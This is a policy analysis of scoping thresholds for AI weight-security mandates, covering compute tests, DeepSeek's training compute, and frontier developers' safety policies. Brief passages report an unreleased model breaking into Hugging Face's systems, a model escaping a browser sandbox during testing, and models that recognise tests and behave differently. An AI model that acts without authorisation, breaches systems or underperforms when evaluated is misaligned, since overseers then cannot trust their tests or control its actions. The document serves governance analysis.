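### The proposals from Anthropic, ARI and OpenAI

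Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* in June, mainly for federal legislation. The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and also pass one of two yearly financial tests: AI revenue above $500 million, or an AI research and development budget above $1 billion. Its compute threshold is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's. Anthropic says it based the thresholds on its current understanding of how much training a potentially dangerous model requires, but the framework does not give the evidence.

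The framework's security duties are the broadest of the proposals compared here. Covered developers would have to protect weights, training infrastructure, partners' access and internal development processes against both outsiders and insiders. The protection would have to be proportionate to the harm a theft could cause. Developers would also have to test their defences regularly, including those around algorithmic secrets, and tell the government what kinds of weakness they found. Outside evaluators with special access to a model would need suitable protection too. The framework does not specify which attackers a developer must withstand.

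Anthropic has since turned the framework into a draft bill and shared it with members of Congress, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The draft is private. Baker Botts repeats the framework's revenue and spending figures but does not say whether the bill keeps them.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), uses a lower spending threshold and no revenue test. It would cover a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and has spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. That would include the laboratory in the previous section that had no revenue and spent $300 million on one model. But because the test counts only the past year's spending, the laboratory could leave coverage a year after it stopped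 training.

ARI's five risk areas, which include biological and other weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, cover what models might do but omit theft. The regulator could add new areas, but a legislature that adopted the blueprint as a security mandate would itself need to add theft.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require companies to protect unreleased weights with cybersecurity and defences against insiders. It refers to "the most capable frontier models" and to developers above "specified capability thresholds", but does not give the thresholds, so it is unclear which companies it would cover. OpenAI recommends building on the California, New York and Illinois laws, so Congress might infer that their thresholds apply, but OpenAI does not explicitly adopt them.

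*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, criticises this omission. OpenAI promises to spare start-ups, but Khan compares the required audits and tests to a tollbooth at the point where a start-up enters the frontier. She writes that until someone sets the threshold and decides who pays, no one can tell whether the plan protects innovation or entrenches established companies.

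| Proposal | Compute | Money | Updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, large tier | More than 10^26 | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, over 36 months | Official can only raise thresholds; review every two years |
| Anthropic | More than 10^25 | More than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending, per year | Agency reviews criteria every year |
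| ARI | At least 10^26 | At least $100 million on training, past year | Regulator adjusts compute threshold on a fixed cycle |
| OpenAI | No figure | No figure | Not specified |

ARI and Anthropic both expect compute to become a worse guide as algorithms improve. ARI wants the regulator to eventually adopt a definition based on capabilities, with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Department of Commerce. Anthropic says a capability threshold may make sense later. A later section covers bills that already use capability tests.

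### What changes when "and" becomes "or"

Adding a condition to a law's coverage test with "and" can only shrink the group it covers, while adding one with "or" can only enlarge it. The invented cases below illustrate this using the FRONTIER Act's large tier. Every developer has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, and the last two columns apply the bill's figures, first with "and" and then with "or".

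| Developer | Revenue, 36 months | AI spending, 36 months | Revenue and spending (the bill) | Revenue or spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research laboratory with no products | $0 | $4.5 billion | Not large | Large |
| Growing start-up | $180 million | $1.2 billion | Large | Large |
| Industrial group with one frontier model | $150 billion | $750 million | Not large | Large |
| Low-cost laboratory | $40 million | $400 million | Not large | Not large |

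The research laboratory is the clearest argument against requiring companies to meet both the spending and revenue conditions. The spending condition already keeps small start-ups out of the large tier, so the revenue condition exempts only companies that have spent at least $1 billion and sold almost nothing. A thief has as much reason to steal from them as from the start-up. The laboratory might still qualify by accident if interest counts as revenue, which the bill does not specify, since $1 billion in the bank at 4% would earn $50 million in 15 months.

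Changing "and" to "or" would solve this problem, but it would also put any frontier developer with $50 million in revenue in the large tier. Deleting the revenue condition would be more precise. It would bring in the research laboratory and leave out the industrial group, although a legislature worried about theft might want to cover both.

The word "or" also makes the test harder to avoid, because a company would have to keep both figures low. Casper and colleagues made the same argument about cost and compute.

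Still, the level of the thresholds can matter more than whether "and" or "or" joins them. Assume the four developers' revenue and spending stay the same from year to year. Anthropic's test uses "or", but it would cover only the research laboratory, which spends $1.5 billion a year, and possibly the industrial group if it earned enough from AI. It would not cover the start-up, which spends $400 million a year and earns $60 million. ARI's test would cover all three if each spent at least $100 million a year on training. The low-cost laboratory spends about $133 million a year on AI, so ARI's test would cover it only if at least $100 million of that went on training.

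### Tests written by the companies they would cover

ARI notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation. Companies have information that legislators need, such as how much compute a dangerous model takes, but they also have an interest in where the threshold falls. An established developer that already has a security programme spends little extra to comply with a mandate, while a rival that has just crossed the threshold must build a programme from scratch. A company could also favour a vague threshold because it could try again to influence the details when an agency wrote them.

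Khan expects the measurements behind a law to be the most lasting source of influence. OpenAI wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop its methods with the developers it assesses, so a neutral statute could come to depend on the industry's own benchmarks. Khan recommends that the government publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and decide the final wording itself.

A particular test may still be good despite these concerns. Anthropic's compute threshold would cover more models than any of the state laws, and its financial test exempts most start-ups, so the proposal does not look like an attempt to burden small rivals. It would also cover Anthropic itself. Legislators can check any company's proposal by asking which of its competitors fall just inside and just outside the line, and by requesting the evidence for each figure. They can also compare it with the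 test in ARI's blueprint, which comes from outside the industry.

### The bills in late 2026

Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that it could appear as early as the following week. Five days later the senators were still debating it, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). They were considering a "duty of care", under which the Secretary of Commerce could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm and send government auditors to test their products. The bill would also give federal courts a role if the government wanted to block a model, and it would override some state laws.

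Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable", and its report gives no threshold for which developers the duty would cover. A reasonable developer presumably guards its weights, but that wording would leave officials and courts to decide how strong the security must be, as SB 1047 would have done. The bill was also unlikely to pass because President Trump had said that existing powers were adequate.

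On November 5, Baker Botts described Anthropic's draft as early and one of several competing AI safety proposals before Congress. The FRONTIER Act will lapse, as the 2024 Senate bill did, if both houses have not passed it when the 119th Congress ends in early January 2027. Its sponsors would then have to introduce it again.

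## DeepSeek-V3 and R1: capable models trained below the thresholds

Almost every law and bill described so far uses a compute threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. The Chinese company DeepSeek has trained models that competed with those of much richer American developers, using less compute than either threshold. DeepSeek published the weights of these models, so nobody needs to steal them. The models still matter for a security mandate because another developer could use similar methods to train a model below the thresholds, keep its weights secret and have no duty to protect them.

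### DeepSeek-V3's training compute

DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose language model, in December 2024. It has 671 billion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it uses only a small part of the network for each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), 37 billion parameters are active for each token, and the company trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The token formula introduced earlier gives:

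6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about 30 times below 10^26 and 3 times below 10^25.

The chip method gives a similar answer. Pretraining, the main run on general text, took 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. At peak speed for 16-bit numbers, those hours would yield 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so the formula's total implies 35% utilisation. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high, which halves the implied utilisation to about 17%. Both figures are plausible, since Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes 15% to 35% for pretraining.

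DeepSeek estimated that the whole run cost $5.6 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour. That figure excludes earlier research and trial runs. Under Casper and colleagues' accounting rules, the compute used for trial versions of V3 would count towards its total. Those trials would have to use about twice the final run's compute to bring V3 to 10^25 FLOP, which is possible, but about 29 times as much to bring it to 10^26. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that basic research is a grey area, because a developer may use its results in many later models.

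### How V3 and R1 compared with their rivals

In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It did better than both on Chinese factual questions, worse than both on English ones, and slightly worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet at software engineering.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it made by further training V3 to reason step by step. *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models, rates R1 as equal to OpenAI's o1 in reasoning and much cheaper to train. Bommasani and colleagues, advising California's governor, listed R1 among the frontier models of March 2025, alongside OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and xAI's Grok-3.

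Epoch AI identified Grok-3 as the first model above 10^26 FLOP, so the experts' list put R1 next to a model that had probably used many times its compute. R1 would have met California's later definition of a frontier model only if its further training had used almost 30 times as much compute as V3's pretraining.

### DeepSeek's 2026 models

DeepSeek kept V3's design for every model until April 2026, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. It then released V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash. The company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives enough detail to apply the same formula.

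| Model | Active parameters | Pretraining tokens | Pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 (December 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| V4-Flash (April 2026) | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| V4-Pro (April 2026) | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP |

V4-Pro falls 3% short of the EU's threshold, which is less than the formula's error. The table also leaves out the training that followed pretraining. DeepSeek trained specialist models for subjects such as mathematics and coding, then distilled them into one. An anonymous online summary titled *DeepSeek V4* puts this later stage at more than 10% of the pretraining cost for an earlier model, V3.2. The same share would bring V4-Pro to about 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP, so the presumption of systemic risk could depend on a stage whose size outsiders have to guess. The model card that DeepSeek (2026) issued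 for V4 describes its size, licence and data but gives no compute total.

In September DeepSeek (2026) announced V4.1-Flash, which it says outperforms the larger V4-Pro, and began withdrawing V4-Pro. V4.1-Flash uses 8 billion active parameters to read a token and 16 billion to write one. Even at 16 billion, pretraining would need about 104 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, three times as many as V4-Pro was trained on. V4.1-Flash therefore probably took less pretraining compute than V4-Pro, although DeepSeek says it also used more reinforcement learning. Tom's Hardware's *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever* reports that an October revision scored 45 on an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, compared with 58 for the leading model, Claude Opus 5.5.

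DeepSeek's next model may be much larger. The company plans to train V5 on Huawei chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). An analyst quoted in Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) believes the model in training has more than 2 trillion parameters. If the same share of them were active as in V4-Pro, training on 33 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold but far below the American one. DeepSeek could afford a larger run. Its latest funding round raised US$15 billion, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*, and a run of 10^26 FLOP cost about $159 million in the earlier example.

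### Better algorithms

V3 saved compute mainly by using only a small part of its network for each token. Training on the same tokens with all 671 billion parameters active would have taken 6 × 10^25 FLOP, or 18 times as much. That larger run would probably have produced a better model, so the 18-fold difference probably overstates the gain in efficiency. Comparing models of similar ability is fairer. In DeepSeek's internal tests, the V4-Flash base model beat the V3.2 base model on most benchmarks, although V4-Flash used about a quarter less pretraining compute than V3.

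Researchers express such gains as the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed level of ability falls each year. Published estimates include about 3, about 6, and a range of 16 to 60. The Reason Foundation's figure of a doubling every 16 months, cited earlier, is a factor of only 1.7 a year. The table applies each rate to an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today.

| Rate per year | FLOP needed after one year | FLOP needed after two years | Months until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
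|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 5.9 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 53 |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 |
| 16 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 10 |
| 60 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 |

The estimates differ this much partly because researchers can define "the same ability" in different ways. Measuring how well a model predicts text misses most of what later training adds. Scores on public benchmarks capture more of it, but they can rise because developers train for the tests or copy a stronger model's answers. Followers can also catch up with an existing model faster than the leaders improve, because they know what is possible and can learn from published methods.

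The highest rate may describe a burst of progress at particular tasks, but it is hard to believe over two years. At that rate, a model trained two years from now with 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP would be as capable as today's 10^26 models, yet it would fall below the 10^23 FLOP that the European Commission uses to decide whether a model is general-purpose. Even at 3 times a year, a threshold of 10^26 would have to fall to about 10^25 within about two years to keep covering the same capability, and the FRONTIER Act would forbid officials from lowering it.

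### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

The training that follows pretraining, much of it reinforcement learning, once took only about 1% of a model's training compute. Around September 2024, new methods for training reasoning models made it possible to reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

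Suppose a developer once needed 10^26 FLOP of pretraining and 10^24 FLOP of later training. With the new methods it needs 10^25 FLOP of pretraining and the same later training, or 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in total. California's law and the FRONTIER Act count reinforcement learning, but they would still not cover the model, because the total has fallen by a factor of nine. Epoch AI calls its tenfold figure rough, since it comes from limited data and varies with the benchmark.

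The effect can reach a leading developer. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely took less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, though it did better on many useful tasks such as coding. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP if OpenAI had kept multiplying compute about a hundredfold with each generation. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI chose a smaller model because it was under pressure to release something soon and the new methods were not ready for a model as large as GPT-4.5.

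This creates a problem for laws that set security requirements model by model. If GPT-4.5 was above a threshold and GPT-5 below it, such a law could require OpenAI to guard its older, weaker model more carefully than its best one. The FRONTIER Act has this weakness, because its duty to secure weights applies only to models above the compute threshold. A legislature could avoid it by requiring a covered developer to protect any model that performs at least as well in tests as one of its covered models.

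Epoch AI expected the drop to be temporary. Reinforcement learning had taken little extra compute to scale up because it started from a small base, but by one estimate its compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that pace it would soon make up a large share of the total, and each further increase would require much more compute. Epoch AI predicted that OpenAI's next flagship model would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. It also said that GPT-5's development as a whole, including experiments, probably used more compute than GPT-4.5's. A test based on research spending would have captured that increase.

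Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that slower growth in pretraining could weaken regulators' assumption that they can watch a few companies because only a few can afford enormous training runs. If progress comes from cheaper methods instead, more companies could build leading models, and regulators would no longer know in advance which companies to watch or which models to designate.

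### Compute spent when the model is used

A developer or user can also get more from a finished model by letting it reason for longer, make many attempts, or run as an agent that uses tools and checks its results. This extra computation doesn't add to the training total, and Ansari's survey of the main compute thresholds in *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of them counts it. He suggests that an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training when a model answers at once might need only 10^24 if the model works much longer on each answer.

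Suppose a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts and the user can recognise a correct solution. The chance of at least one success in 300 attempts is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. Repeated attempts work well for exploiting software vulnerabilities, because an attacker can run each exploit to see whether it succeeds, but much less well in biology, where checking an answer may take weeks in a laboratory.

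DeepSeek pretrained V4-Flash with about a quarter of the compute it used for V4-Pro. DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash reached comparable scores on reasoning tasks when it was allowed to reason for longer. Even then, it remained behind on factual knowledge and the hardest agentic tasks.

The danger of a stolen model therefore depends partly on how much computing power the thief has. An amateur with one machine cannot run hundreds of attempts at every step of a long task, but a state's hacking unit can. A legislature cannot count this future computing power toward a model's training total, but it can require evaluators to test the model with as much computing power as a well-funded attacker would use, and base the developer's security requirements on the results.

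### Distillation

Distillation also makes training compute a less reliable guide to a model's ability, because the student model benefits from computation that its developer may never have performed. Suppose a developer collects a million answers of 2,000 tokens each from a stronger model. Training a model of V3's size on those 2 billion tokens takes 4.4 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a seven-thousandth of the compute used to pretrain V3. The student can gain useful skills from this small amount of training, though it does not match the teacher.

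When one company owns both the teacher and the student model, regulators can count the teacher's compute towards the student's total, as Casper and colleagues propose. They could also presume that a model distilled from a covered one needs the same protection until tests show otherwise. This would cover the small models that New York's amended law seems to leave out.

Neither approach works when the teacher model belongs to a rival. Casper and colleagues would count what a developer buys from other companies, including queries to their models, and would accept an estimate of the compute involved. But producing a million answers takes very little compute. Training the rival's model took far more, and the student's developer neither supplied that compute nor knows the total.

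Rivals appear to use this method. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of using fraudulent accounts to collect millions of answers from its Claude models for training. Anthropic is a competitor, and its accusation does not establish how much the companies gained. If the accusation is right, compute estimates such as those above understate what went into some of their models, and no accounting rule could determine by how much.

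Even if a mandate made every developer protect its weights perfectly, other developers could still copy some of a model's abilities by training on its answers to customers. The mandate's scope can address this only by covering the student model, which is the one trained on those answers. A legislature could require developers to declare any large-scale training on another model's outputs, so that a regulator can test the resulting model regardless of how much compute was used to train it. A developer that obtained the outputs fraudulently would have a strong reason not to declare the training.

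### The defence of compute as a first filter

Compute still matters because large developers can use better algorithms too. If one company trains with 5 × 10^26 FLOP and another with V3's 3.3 × 10^24, the larger company has about 150 times as much compute. A method that triples what each operation achieves helps both and leaves that ratio unchanged. The smaller company can catch up only with methods that the larger one lacks or does not use. If algorithmic efficiency grows 6-fold a year, the smaller company would need a lead of nearly three years in methods to close the gap. At 16-fold a year, it would need almost two.

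Such a lead is unlikely to last. DeepSeek described V3's methods in detail, so American developers could adopt them, while many of the American companies' own methods remain secret. The most capable model at any given time should therefore usually come from a developer with a great deal of compute. DeepSeek's record fits this. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, scored about the same on Epoch's index of general ability as OpenAI's o4-mini, released that April. DeepSeek itself estimated that V4-Pro trailed the leaders by three to six months.

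The argument is about developers more than single models. Epoch AI notes that the models trained with the most compute were not always the best. Most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more and did not clearly beat them. A company with a lot of compute can produce an excellent small model even if its largest one disappoints.

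A security mandate also has to protect models that are dangerous but not the best of their time. The value of protecting such a model depends on how quickly its abilities become available to everyone, since guarding it achieves little once a published model can do the same. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, abilities that appear in the leading models are likely to be widely available in less than a year.

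Suppose a leading developer trains a dangerous model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and a published model matches it 12 months later. A follower can build an equally capable model below 10^26 FLOP once training methods are five times as efficient. If efficiency improves threefold a year, that takes 18 months, and the published model is already available by then. At sixfold a year it takes 11 months, and at sixteenfold only 7, so the follower could have a dangerous model, with no duty to guard it, for up to five months before the published one appears. That period would be much longer if governments or companies stopped the publication of dangerous models.

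Supporters of compute thresholds therefore tend to recommend them as a first filter. Casper and colleagues cite Heim and Koessler's argument that compute correlates with ability and risk, and that developers can measure it early. Ansari, a critic of thresholds, also finds them useful for identifying models that deserve attention but insufficient by themselves. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds in general "often imperfect but necessary" and want governments to be able to change the measure as well as the cutoff.

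A filter of this kind has to be set low, because a harmless model above the threshold needs only a test to be released from the duty, while a dangerous model below it may never be tested. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would miss V3 and all three of the 2026 models discussed here. A threshold of 10^25 might cover V4-Pro, but covering V3 would require one of about 3 × 10^24.

### What evidence would break the defence

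The defence assumes that dangerous ability comes from general ability, which grows with scale. A small model trained on specialised data could be an exception. Training a hypothetical DNA model with 10 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about 800 times less than 10^26. Large developers would not necessarily have a better version, because its ability would come from biological data that they may not have used. The model would just exceed the separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP that President Biden's order set for such models.

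A high score at predicting the effects of mutations would not by itself show that the model is dangerous. Controlled tests would be stronger evidence if people using the model completed a hazardous step more often than people using the best general-purpose models. It would also be useful to test the two kinds of model together, since a general-purpose agent might operate a specialised model for someone without the training to use it. If such tests found a large effect, lowering the general threshold would not solve the problem in California or the EU, because their definitions exclude specialised models regardless of compute. Both would need a separate rule for biology, based on the training data or on the tests themselves.

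Evidence from general-purpose models could also undermine the defence. Regulators could run the same tests of dangerous abilities on models trained with 10^24 FLOP or more and count how many of the dangerous ones fall below the threshold. In the invented example of ten developers, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP missed one dangerous model in three. Regulators could handle an occasional miss by designation. But if a third of real dangerous models fell below the threshold, or if the leading developers' best models regularly did, compute would be a poor way to decide even which models to test.

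## Developers' own safety policies: security triggered by tested capability

Training compute, revenue and research spending are indirect signs that a model may be dangerous. Several developers also test the model itself, and have published policies that promise stronger protection for its weights if tests show that its dangerous abilities have reached a stated level. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve developers with such policies. The policies are voluntary, but they offer the only practical experience so far of tying security to tested ability.

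### From a threshold to a security level

A capability trigger links a risk domain, such as biological weapons, to a level of protection. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Testing this directly would mean letting novices try to build a weapon, so testers use substitutes, such as asking the model to solve laboratory problems or having biologists question it at length. The company then judges whether the model has reached the threshold and, if it has, applies the protections it has promised.

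Three policies were current in late 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April. OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) by August 2026 but still used the 2025 thresholds to classify a new model that September. The table gives the thresholds and protections most relevant to theft.

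| Developer | What the model can do | Security that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly help people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons | The company's "ASL-3" controls, or better |
| Anthropic | Replace scarce world-class specialists in developing new chemical or biological weapons | Controls at least as strong as ASL-3 |
| OpenAI, "High" level | For example, automate whole cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended targets | "High" security controls during development |
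| OpenAI, "Critical" level | For example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help | No further development until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard |
| Google DeepMind | Reach a "critical capability level" for misuse | Security Level 2+ |

Anthropic has two more thresholds, one for AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them and one for the automation of research. OpenAI also sets High and Critical levels for biology and chemistry, and for AI that improves itself. Anthropic has no threshold for hacking, so a model with exceptional hacking skills and ordinary knowledge of biology could reach OpenAI's highest level without meeting either of Anthropic's weapons thresholds.

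The protections are also hard to compare. ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is mainly meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers. Google DeepMind's level starts from RAND's SL2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, according to the summary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. OpenAI lists practices such as encryption, strict access limits and outside audits, but does not say which attackers they should stop. Another critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, argues that the document is a weak commitment because its safeguards sections don't state how much assurance the safeguards must provide.

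### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's reason was that if one developer paused while the others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace.

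The two lists differ most on security. For models that could replace leading weapons specialists or automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that the industry reach roughly SL4, the level for defending against leading state-sponsored hackers. For the weapons-capable models, Anthropic itself promises protection at least as strong as ASL-3. For models that can automate AI research, it promises to complete ambitious research projects on defending against the best-resourced attackers. It commits to delaying development only in some circumstances, such as when it clearly leads every competitor in building a model that can automate AI research. It also publishes a roadmap of security goals, but GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that these are not hard commitments.

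Anthropic says it cannot commit alone to the level of security it thinks necessary, which is an argument for a legal mandate. A law that bound all the relevant developers would remove much of the competitive reason not to commit, although it might not cover foreign rivals.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The preceding model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the weapons threshold to need only the company's basic protections, but it had improved on some related tasks. Anthropic therefore decided to give its next, most advanced model ASL-3 protections even if it had not yet established that the model needed them.

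Opus 4 then did clearly better than 3.7 Sonnet on some of the tests, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers told Anthropic that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had examined. Even so, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and that such judgements take longer as models approach it. Anthropic applied the ASL-3 protections because it could not rule out that they were needed, and said it might remove them if further tests showed they were unnecessary. It judged that another new model, Claude Sonnet 4, was not near the threshold. Because both models came from the same company, a test of company size or spending could not have separated them.

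ASL-3 included more than 100 security controls. One required two people to authorise access to the weights, and under another Anthropic began limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held them. With a limit of 10 megabits per second, for example, an attacker would need about 18 days to copy 2 terabytes of weights, and the company might notice in that time.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had less warning. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on evaluations from the previous few days, the company "cannot rule out" that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than High. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access, and better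 protection and encryption of the weights.

On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that some Astra training and testing met the new requirements but a significant number of tasks were still on hold. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after another of its unreleased models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. It was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which it restarted on August 28.

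OpenAI confirmed the Critical level on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than OpenAI's previous model and also used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and gained full control of a hardened operating system, starting from an ordinary user account. Days later, OpenAI released the model with limits on its most advanced hacking abilities.

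The case shows how hard it is to hold a company to a trigger it wrote itself. The 2025 framework said OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached Critical, and would "halt further development" at Critical until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. When Astra arrived, the update was unfinished, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) also reported. OpenAI stopped only the work that fell short of its new requirements. It wrote those requirements after the model existed and decided for itself that they were sufficient, though it could argue that they were the safeguards and controls the framework required it to specify.

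In its September account, OpenAI named two routes to severe harm, malicious people using Astra and Astra acting without authorisation, but said little about someone stealing the weights. In its August post, it promised to protect the weights better but did not name the attackers this protection should stop, so outsiders cannot tell whether Astra had anything like SL4.

### Weights exist before the verdict

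Both companies had a working model before they knew how dangerous it was. OpenAI took 25 days to confirm its first warning about Astra, and the weights had existed for some time before the warning. A thief who copied them on August 5 would have obtained a Critical model from systems that OpenAI had not yet upgraded to protect one. Anthropic prepared its ASL-3 controls in advance but activated ASL-3 as part of the launch of Opus 4, after it had trained and tested the model.

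A developer can narrow this gap by forecasting a model's abilities before training. OpenAI's framework calls for extra safeguards both for models that have reached Critical and for models that the company forecasts will reach it. But forecasts are unreliable. Anthropic's early policy called for a sixfold buffer between a tested model and the threshold. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP, for example, would have a large enough buffer only if the tests suggested that a similar model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP would still fall short of the threshold. Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024 because the science of testing was too immature to determine how large it should be.

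Companies can also protect a model unless they can show that it is well below the threshold. Anthropic did this with Opus 4, and OpenAI similarly tightened security before it had confirmed Astra's level. Since April 2026 Google DeepMind has had "tracked capability levels", which call for assessment and proportionate safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. Google DeepMind (2025) says it also applies some security measures before that point as part of ordinary development.

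A precautionary trigger distinguishes between models only while testers can still clear some of them. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whatever the threshold tests found. If developers can no longer clear any leading model, a precautionary trigger covers all of them, as would a rule that names the most capable models.

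The third remedy is to test checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. OpenAI's framework allows for this when a model might pose severe risks before release. Suppose training takes 66 days, as in the earlier example, and the company tests a checkpoint from day 33. If the result takes 25 days, as it did with Astra, it arrives on day 58, eight days before training ends. The developer must also have the defences ready to switch on, and later training may add abilities that the checkpoint lacked. Developers can therefore use checkpoint tests to raise a model's protection early, but they should not lower it because of a good result at day 33.

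### How much the tests can establish

The best available check on the biology tests is a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, in which 153 novices tried laboratory work with or without help from mid-2025 AI models, the generation of Opus 4. The core task was completed by 5.2% of those with AI help and 6.6% of those without it.

The trial gives no sign that AI helped novices finish, but it does not show that AI is harmless. The percentages match four successes among 77 people with AI and five among 76 without it. By a standard approximation, which is rough with so few successes, AI's true effect on the success rate could be anywhere from a decrease of 9 percentage points to an increase of 6. AI might therefore have nearly doubled the success rate, from 6.6% to about 12.7%, without the trial detecting it. Researchers would need about 320 people in each group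 to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

Trials on that scale are slow. This one appeared about nine months after Anthropic released Opus 4, and by then the company had moved on to Opus 4.6. If a law required proof from such a trial before a security duty applied, regulators would always be judging models that developers had already replaced. Quicker tests of what a model knows can make it look more dangerous than it is, because they can miss the practical difficulties that defeat novices in the laboratory.

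Tests can also make a model look safer than it is. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's capability because people keep finding better ways to use a finished model. It also tests versions that rarely refuse dangerous requests, which suits a security mandate because a thief can remove the refusals. In 2024 Anthropic found that some of its evaluations had omitted basic techniques such as letting the model make several attempts. Models can also recognise that they are in a test and behave differently. Hacking ability is easier to measure than biological capability because an attack on a test system either works or does not, which may explain why OpenAI could settle Astra's level in less than a month.

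### The developer as judge

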